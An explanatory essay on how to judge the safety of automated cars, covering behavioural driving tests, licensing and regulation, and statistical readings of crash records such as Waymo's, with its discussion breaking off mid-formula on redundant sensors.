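A driving examiner watches a learner drive, rather than checking how many pedestrians the learner can find in a set of photographs. Some engineers and regulators want to judge automated cars in much the same way, by giving the whole system a series of tasks and seeing whether it completes them safely.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's testing centre for automated vehicles, called for a national driving test for these vehicles in the United States in October 2024. He wanted the test to show whether a car can turn left across traffic without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and yield to a small pedestrian, according to TTNews' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*. Federal regulators had only voluntary guidelines for such cars and let companies certify their own. Liu argued that a company confident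 enough to deploy cars widely should find a basic test easy, though he accepted that no test could prevent every crash.

### A syllabus for cars

Engineers call each skill in such a test a behavioural competency. The best-known list came from California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. The list had 28 entries, such as merging at high speed and navigating roundabouts, and the US Department of Transportation recommended it to manufacturers. Waymo added 19 more in its 2017 safety report. Work zones and police officers directing traffic were among the original 28, yet Waymo's cars had trouble with both in 2026. A list helps testers remember what to examine, but they still have to decide how many work zones a car must get through, and of what kinds.

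Liu's group has published a two-part examination for deciding whether an autonomous vehicle is competent enough to drive safely, which it developed at Mcity, the university's mock town for testing vehicles. The first version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), called the first part the Driver Licensing Test. The current version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), renames it the Behavioral Competency Test. The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the car in random traffic.

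The testers start with a library of competencies and keep those that matter where the car will operate. For city driving in Michigan, they chose 14. These cover the types of collision, such as head-on and rear-end, that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021. Two rear-end crashes can have quite different causes, so a car that passes wouldn't necessarily avoid 63.3% of crashes.

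The testers turn each competency into a scenario that a few numbers can describe. In the cut-in scenario, another car moves into the automated car's lane, ahead of it, at a constant speed. Cases differ only in the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car begins to move over. The testers take 11,701 real cut-ins from a public driving dataset and calculate how hard the automated car would have to brake in each possible case. They leave out trivial cases and those where nobody could avoid a collision, then sort the rest into low, medium and high risk. A high-risk case requires harder braking than people used in about 99% of the recorded cut-ins.

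The testers assume that a car that passes one test case will probably pass similar ones. For harder cases, they assume this holds over a smaller range, so they test more cases where the risk is high. They use a formula to convert the coverage into a level of confidence, and add cases until that confidence reaches 95%.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption about similar cases. If the 36 cut-in cases were a random sample, a car could pass them all and still fail up to 8% of cut-ins. Cars also don't always do well in cases that look easier than one they have passed. In the IIHS tests, for example, the Honda CR-V slowed less for a dummy in white after the testers doubled the crosswalk lighting.

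### How an open-source driving system did

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the examination to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. They tested the 14 competencies in 783 simulated cases. The system attempted each case three times, for a total of 2,349 runs. A collision in any run fails the case, a failed case fails the competency, and a failed competency fails the whole examination.

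Autoware passed 6 of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car that cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car that strays into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a car turning left | 99 | 56% | Fail |
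| Turn left without a protected signal | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |

The testers also grade how cautiously the system drives, because a car that brakes much harder than other drivers expect may cause a rear-end collision. In 71% of the 150 crosswalk runs, Autoware waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. But in six runs it entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it, and a simple "pass" would not have shown either behavior.

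In the second half of the examination, Autoware drove laps of a simulated Mcity among cars that imitate human drivers. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles, and these lapses cause most of the dangerous situations. Liu's group adjusted the lapses until the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to Michigan's real rate of 3.00.

Crashes that rare would take far too long to observe, so the simulator makes dangerous moves more common. At each moment it looks for the car most likely to cause a collision and raises the chance that this car does something dangerous, while the others drive normally. The testers then correct the crash rate for the extra danger:

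$$\Pr(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c(x_i).$$

Here $c(x_i)$ is 1 if lap $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that lap's events in normal traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the more dangerous traffic. For example, if a reckless lane change normally happens once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulator makes it happen once in 10, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

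After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had designed a test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a car that edged in, hit an unknown error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, and the developers fixed it after Liu's group reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation already mentioned in its manual.

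The simulation gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, bypassing its own perception. The failures in the table therefore came from prediction, planning or control, and the results don't show how well the complete system would drive with real sensors, which an examination of the whole system should include. On Mcity's real track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 used its own sensors. It passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues present this only as a demonstration that the method works on a track. If the five cases with the child were a random sample, passing them all would be compatible with failing 45% of such crossings.

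### What examiners take for granted about people

A British driving test includes about 40 minutes on the road. It probably won't include a flooded street, a child in a costume or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The examiner can still pass a learner who drives sensibly, because the learner has also spent at least 17 years learning about water, children and the police.

London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a driving examiner sees some knowledge of the rules and a little driving, and grants a licence on the assumption that the learner has the other abilities that real roads require. Nobody has established that the same assumption holds for a machine.

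The philosophers London and Danks also explain why ordinary vehicle tests aren't enough for automated cars. A braking test limits the stopping distance at a specified speed on a specified surface. With ordinary cruise control, the driver decides whether the road is suitable, but an automated car has to identify its situation before it can choose what to do. To write a performance standard, regulators would have to list those situations in advance, and an automated car is useful largely because it can deal with situations that nobody listed.

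The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more general version of the argument in a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that the person also knows roughly how far someone can throw a frisbee and whether it is edible. Brooks noted that an image-labelling program could produce the same caption without knowing any of this. People overestimate the program because they infer its competence from its performance, as they would with a person. The example is dated, since current AI models can answer questions about frisbees, but a good answer in one situation can still be poor evidence of how a model will perform in another.

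In tests with pedestrians, Autoware had no collisions in 150 runs at a crosswalk but hit pedestrians in 78 of 99 runs away from it. The two sets of runs may differ in difficulty, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. An examiner who saw a person drive as well as Autoware did at the crosswalk would hardly expect that person to hit pedestrians elsewhere. The Uber car in Tempe had a similar weakness, because its software assigned pedestrians a likely destination only when they were near a crosswalk.

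Inferring general competence from a passed driving test isn't perfectly reliable for people either. Newly qualified drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and some countries restrict them from driving at night or carrying young passengers. The objection to this inference also applies only when a system passes. If a car hits a dummy child in ordinary conditions, the examiner can refuse a licence without knowing anything about the car's other abilities.

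### Models that pass medical exams

The same inference has been tested directly in medicine. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now get nearly perfect scores on the written questions of medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led randomised study, examined whether such models help ordinary people decide what to do about an illness.

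Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very bad headache on a night out, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

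When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The conversations show where the information went missing:

| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
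| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The second drop happened because people didn't pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

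The group without a language model did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. The four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all answers were right. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that question, which is still far from expert.

An exam question lists the symptoms that matter. The exam doesn't need to test whether a human doctor can ask a patient the right questions, because a doctor who passes has usually learned that too. Bean and colleagues checked whether exam results predicted which scenarios would go well. They gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios and found little connection between the models' scores and how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

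When a second language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Driving tests that use simulated traffic could have a similar problem. The Michigan simulator reproduces how often human drivers crash, which is a useful check, but its simulated drivers could still react to an automated car differently from real ones.

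The study's data are from August to October 2024, and much stronger models have replaced the three it used. A newer model may ask better questions, but we couldn't tell that from its exam score. The participants were also paid £2.25 to read about an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or less carefully out of panic.

### Random tests, more tests and limited licences

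One reply to the objection is to make the test unpredictable, because developers who know the exact cases can tune the car to pass them. Random traffic prevents this and also produces combinations no examiner would have thought of, like the one that trapped Autoware in the roundabout.

Random traffic still varies only in ways the programmers built into the simulator. The Autoware tests took place in simulated daylight and sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph. None of the 14 competencies involved a school bus, a flood or a police officer. The simulator also uses a model of human driving to estimate which situations are dangerous, so it concentrates on situations that a human would find difficult. A situation that confuses only a machine appears only by chance.

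Another reply is to test much more. No learner could take a driving test with 2,349 parts, but a simulated car can, and one examination can serve for every car that runs the same software. This advantage over testing people makes the comparison with a 40-minute test somewhat unfair. However, changing the software may invalidate the result for the entire fleet. More cases also help only with the situations they cover, so doubling the number of cut-in tests would not show how the car handles floods.

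A third reply is to limit the licence to what the evidence covers. Tate, Grier and colleagues proposed this for military systems in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and has trouble with strong winds and tall obstacles. Its first licence might allow it to fly only in light winds over flat ground. Later licences could permit strong winds or obstacles, but not both, and the last would permit general use.

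The evidence for each licence goes into "dependability cases", which resemble safety cases but can also cover security and how well the system does its job. They can include test results, mathematical proofs about the software, the system's record in similar conditions and the developer's track record. There is no fixed pass mark, so the licensing authority has to decide whether it is confident enough for the particular mission. It must reassess when the design changes or the system learns something new.

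Tate and colleagues propose scoring the tests with "normative oracles". An oracle consists of a standard for good behaviour, a way to compare the system's behaviour with it, and a score. It can score behaviour even if no one knows the best action in advance. For example, choosing a route over rough ground is difficult, but it is easy to see afterwards that the vehicle got stuck.

An oracle has to stay independent of the system it judges. On the Boeing 787, developers took an existing check for misaligned transponder packets and built it into the software that handled them. They didn't add a new outside check, so they failed to notice how often packets were misaligned and how long the software took to recover. A car's developers could make the same mistake by building an examiner's test into the car and then treating a pass as independent evidence.

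London and Danks also favour staged permission, and take drug approval as their model. Developers would first look for the system's limits in simulation and on closed tracks. They would then test it on real roads in carefully chosen conditions, from easy to difficult, and finally measure its reliability in closely monitored use. A regulator with access to all the data would approve the system only for the conditions in which it had met the targets, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. Because approval would cover only those conditions, a delivery truck that serves a few fixed depots would need a new assessment before it could deliver to any address in a city, even with the same hardware and software.

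This is the best of the three replies because what the licence allows goes least beyond what testers have seen. One weakness is that the car must also be competent at noticing when it is leaving the approved conditions. Another is that the last stage is partly an experiment on other road users, who, unlike patients in a drug trial, never agreed to take part. London and Danks accept this concern, but answer that some learning on public roads is unavoidable and that a regulator able to stop the trial is better than none.

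### The careful and competent driver

British law judges human drivers by whether they drive as a careful and competent driver would, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this benchmark to machines. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer with them than without them. Before a vehicle can drive itself on public roads, it must satisfy a "self-driving test", which is a legal condition and not a drive with an examiner. The makers must intend the vehicle to travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally.

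The government published its draft principles in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles*. The government regards careful and competent driving as a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drunk, distracted and tired drivers. The ten principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design.

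None of the principles contains a number, though some people had suggested one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government replied that British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, that police collision records are incomplete, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road. These are good reasons not to rely on a collision target before approval, but without a number the assessor has to judge what "careful" means.

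The British government assesses automated vehicles by how they behave. Its driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of behavioural competencies for these vehicles, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark for lane-keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

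*Automated vehicles* says that vehicles that behave as careful and competent drivers do will collectively be as safe as those drivers. London and Danks reject a very similar inference. A machine can show every listed behaviour during an assessment and still fail where a careful person would cope. The Act partly allows for this by requiring ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year.

UN Regulation 157, one of the United Nations vehicle regulations that many countries apply, defines the standard numerically for one narrow task, keeping a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It includes a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver. When another car starts to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

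Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 40 km/h. The model driver covers about 13 m of the gap before braking starts and another 11 m before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 24 m. If the gap is 30 m, a careful driver could prevent the collision, and the automated car is expected to do so too. If the gap is 15 m, the model driver would also crash, so the model classes the collision as unpreventable.

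The model defines "careful and competent" precisely enough to test, but it covers only reacting and braking. A careful person might have seen the other driver drifting and slowed down several seconds earlier. The model also doesn't specify when to slow down for children playing beside a road.

A broader UN regulation, No. 185, covers systems that do all of the driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case, an audited safety management system, and credible tests, and must keep monitoring their vehicles after release. A driving test can therefore provide part of the evidence, but it isn't enough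 for approval.

The consultation on the British principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Sources differ on when the UN rules take effect. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* gave a date within a month of adoption, while the British government expected them to take effect in early 2027.

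## Crash records and other evidence from operation

The crash record of cars in daily service is the most direct evidence of how well a whole system drives, including its sensors, software and remote assistants. It covers whatever situations the cars meet, not just those chosen for a driving test. But serious crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before a lack of crashes is good evidence of safety.

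### How far a car must drive

The rule for endurance runs also applies to collisions. An automated car must drive about three times (2.996 times) the mean distance between human collisions without having one to show, with 95% confidence, that it collides no more often than people do. If people in Germany had one collision of a certain kind every 3.85 million km, the car would have to drive 11.5 million km without such a collision.

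The answer depends on which collisions count. An online calculator called *Driving to Safety* lists German rates for 2019, which give these distances:

| Event | Mean distance between events | Clean distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.28 million km | 0.84 million km |
| Injury | 1.95 million km | 5.8 million km |
| Death | 250 million km | 749 million km |

The 3.85 million km figure matches none of these rates, so anyone who relies on it has to say what kind of collision it describes.

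A car that is safer than human drivers may still fail this test. One with half the human collision rate has only a 22% chance of covering the required distance without a collision, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. After one collision, the required distance rises to 4.7 times the mean distance between collisions for human drivers, and after two it rises to 6.3 times.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing can expect only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. Testing alone therefore can't confirm that critical software meets the one-in-a-billion limits used in aviation.

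Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to safety* (2016) and concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

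A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair reply for cars already on sale, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the evidence before release, since a fleet of that size exposes the public to the risk it is supposed to measure.

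Testing only the detector, on recorded pictures, would also be expensive. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled pictures it would take to show that perception errors cause few enough deaths. The most favourable case requires 1.5 trillion pictures. It uses one picture every 10 m, allows perception errors to account for half of the acceptable risk, and requires the car to be ten times as safe as a human driver. Labelling the pictures would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

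### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo has by far the largest published record. Its *Safety Impact* page, which the company updates regularly, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

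The page breaks injury crashes down by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

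Waymo's researchers built the "expected" column from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where the cars drive, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so they weighted each district by how much Waymo drives there. They also raised the human injury rate, assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo, by contrast, must report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal regulator.

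They also had to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. The usual American statistics count crashes, so comparing them directly with the record of one company's cars would make the company look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

The totals imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers, and about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected. The 95% interval for the reduction is 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. If people had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo's researchers estimate, the reduction in injury crashes would be 64%.

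Waymo has an interest in the result, but the method appeared in peer-reviewed papers and the crash reports come from a public federal database. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, though the mileage figures come only from Waymo.

### What other researchers found

IIHS, which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison without Waymo's benchmark. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from 977 incidents that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They read each description and removed incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on a ramp. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo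 car.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time, with 1.28 such crashes per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human-driven cars did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Front-to-rear crashes fall the least in Waymo's own table, partly because a car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it.

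Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. They counted every "maybe" against Waymo and didn't correct for crashes that people never report, so their figure is more likely too low than too high.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from the weighting, since Waymo's cars concentrate on dense districts and the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. The size of their advantage is therefore much less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

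Another criticism is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the comparison legitimate but add that having fewer crashes than people doesn't make a system "safe". Waymo replies that the average describes the driving its cars replace, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. The second comparison addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are newer, but not the one about drunk drivers.

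Waymo's cars also drive without passengers much of the time, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%. The empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

None of this applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and can include every company that files reports. However, a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this comparison can't show how often a company's cars crash.

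### Injuries and deaths

Waymo's record is long enough to show a lower injury rate than that of human drivers. The advantage would disappear only if the true human rate were less than a fifth of what Waymo estimates. An independent group using a different method also found a large reduction in injuries.

Fatal crash rates are much harder to compare because fatal crashes are rare. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million vehicle miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes. They had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same result.

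In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it matches the average human driver. He calls the company's claims that it is already saving lives "hype". His estimate assumes that the fleet stays the same size, but the fleet has grown quickly. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the cars drove about 50 million miles in the following three months. At that pace, they would cover RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

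Whether the present record is enough depends on how many fatal crashes it contains. Waymo doesn't publish that number separately, but its three or so serious crashes include any deaths. With the IIHS rate as the benchmark, 95% confidence would take:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 285 million |
| 3 | 351 million |

Over 271.3 million miles, zero or one fatal crash would support the claim that Waymo's fatal crash rate is below the benchmark, but two or three would not, so a single crash could change the conclusion. The benchmark may also be too high for Waymo's routes, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in deaths. The large drop in serious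 injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but that is still an inference.

### A good average with a dangerous exception

An average crash rate can stay low even if the cars fail every time in one kind of situation. Suppose an unusual road layout comes up once in 5 million miles, and that a human driver has an injury crash there one time in 1,000 while the automated car has one every time. Over Waymo's mileage, this would add 54 injury crashes, raising the total from 183 to 237, which is still 77% below the human benchmark.

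Crash records can miss real failures entirely. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes without hitting anyone, so those failures added nothing to the crash count. The comparison would have excluded the freeway cases anyway, because it covers only ordinary streets. A system can therefore have a low crash rate while repeatedly making a dangerous mistake around children. If a child steps out during one in 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus, the problem will appear in the crash record only after thousands of violations.

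Breaking the record down by type helps only if there are enough crashes of each type. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars had 1.19 times the human rate of crashes with cyclists. But that figure is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars might have been much safer around cyclists or far more dangerous. Waymo later counted 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, which makes it unlikely that the cars are far more dangerous. Its count of head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, 9 against 13 expected, still doesn't establish a difference from human drivers.

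The categories also describe how vehicles collided, not what the software got wrong. A detector that fails in low sun could cause a few junction crashes, a few pedestrian crashes and a few rear-end crashes without making any row of the table stand out. Finding such a weakness requires looking at individual cases, including those that ended without a collision.

### When the software or the city changes

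The three-times rule works only if the collision rate stays constant, and a software update can change that rate suddenly. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before the release that made them drive past stopped school buses, but none of those miles tested the new behaviour.

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that separating them would leave too few miles for each release, and that safety researchers routinely group versions of a technology, such as automatic brakes from different manufacturers. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far. The combined record is less informative about the newest release, because it mostly shows that Waymo's process for approving software has worked well on average. The injury crash rate was 80% below the human benchmark after 7.1 million miles and is 82% below it now, which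 suggests that no widely used release was far worse than the others.

At the other extreme, one could ignore all earlier miles and start again with each release. If a release lasted a month, the fleet would drive about 17 million miles with it. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes, 3.5 serious ones and 0.4 fatal ones. A month would be plenty to check the rate of injury crashes, and just enough to check the rate of serious crashes if the fleet had none. No single release would produce useful evidence about fatal crashes.

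Developers therefore retest new software in simulation, where they can cover many miles quickly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, found two difficulties with simulating a self-driving golf cart. Timing varied from one simulated run to the next, so they couldn't assume that a software update had caused a change in results. The simulation also missed problems that appeared as soon as they put the real cart on rollers in a laboratory. There, the cart's detector often failed to find a car printed on a white panel, and sometimes classified the whole panel as a bed.

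A safety record from some cities may not hold in a new one, where the cars meet different roads, weather and driving habits. In Atlanta, the newest city in its comparison, Waymo had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. Even allowing for chance, Waymo had at least 74% fewer, so the earlier record was a good guide to injuries there. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The record doesn't show how the cars would do in snow, because it hardly ever snows in any of the five places compared.

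*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) borrows an approach from insurance for such cases. In ordinary credibility weighting, an insurer mixes the local crash rate with the rate from elsewhere:

$$\text{estimate} = Z\,r_{\text{local}} + (1-Z)\,r_{\text{elsewhere}},\qquad Z=\frac{m}{m+k}.$$

Here $m$ is the local mileage and $k$ is the number of local miles that Waymo's experience in other cities counts for. If $k$ is 10 million, that experience supplies about half of the estimate for Atlanta. If $k$ is 1 million, it supplies a tenth. The formula makes the assumption explicit, but choosing $k$ still requires a judgment about how much Atlanta resembles Phoenix.

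Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that a safety case can lose its validity as the system, its surroundings and people's expectations change. A crash record needs a date and a software version for the same reason.

### Near misses

Engineers have looked for ways to reach a conclusion about safety with fewer miles driven, and each replaces some of the driving with an assumption. One way is to use near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from ordinary high water, provides a formula for the most extreme cases.

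Suppose a near miss is an encounter in which two vehicles come within one second of colliding, and a collision is a gap of zero. The theory says that beyond a high enough threshold, the extremes nearly always follow one family of curves. The share of near misses that end in a collision is then

$$\Pr(\text{collision}\mid\text{near miss}) = \left(1+\frac{\xi}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$, in seconds, measures how widely the near misses spread below the threshold, and $\xi$ describes how quickly the extremes die out. Engineers estimate both from the recorded near misses and can predict a collision rate without seeing a collision. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the predictions are:

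| $\xi$ | Collisions per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 0.02 |
| −0.15 | None |

With a sample of 300 near misses, $\xi$ would be uncertain by about ±0.1, a range that covers most of this table.

The method also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. That makes sense for a car that tends to brake late, because it will have many close calls before it hits something. But a car that brakes early for everyone it detects, and not at all for the rare person it doesn't, could have very few near misses before its first fatal crash. Missed detections are the kind of failure to expect from a learned component.

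### Prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine the road record with what engineers already believed from design reviews, simulations and track tests. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car's rate of fatal crashes is a tenth of the human rate $\lambda$, and think that otherwise it is no better than a person's. After $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the odds in the car's favour are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{e^{-n\lambda/10}}{e^{-n\lambda}} = 9\,e^{0.9\,n\lambda}.$$

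Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes $0.83/\lambda$ miles instead of $3/\lambda$. At the death rate RAND used, that is about 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

The engineers need fewer miles only because they begin 90% confident. If they begin at 50%, they need about 300 million miles, more than in the calculation without any prior belief. The result is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the starting figure, and a developer has an incentive to choose a high one. That evidence can't include the road miles used in the calculation, because they would then be counted twice. If the starting figure is chosen honestly, the calculation is still valuable, because ignoring years of careful testing would also be unreasonable.

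### Redundant sensors

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* how BMW justified its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving. Its alternative is to test the parts separately and calculate how often the whole system will fail.

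In their simplified example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor misses nobody, another misses one person and the last misses two. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate the miss rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same person is

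$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 0.000011.$$

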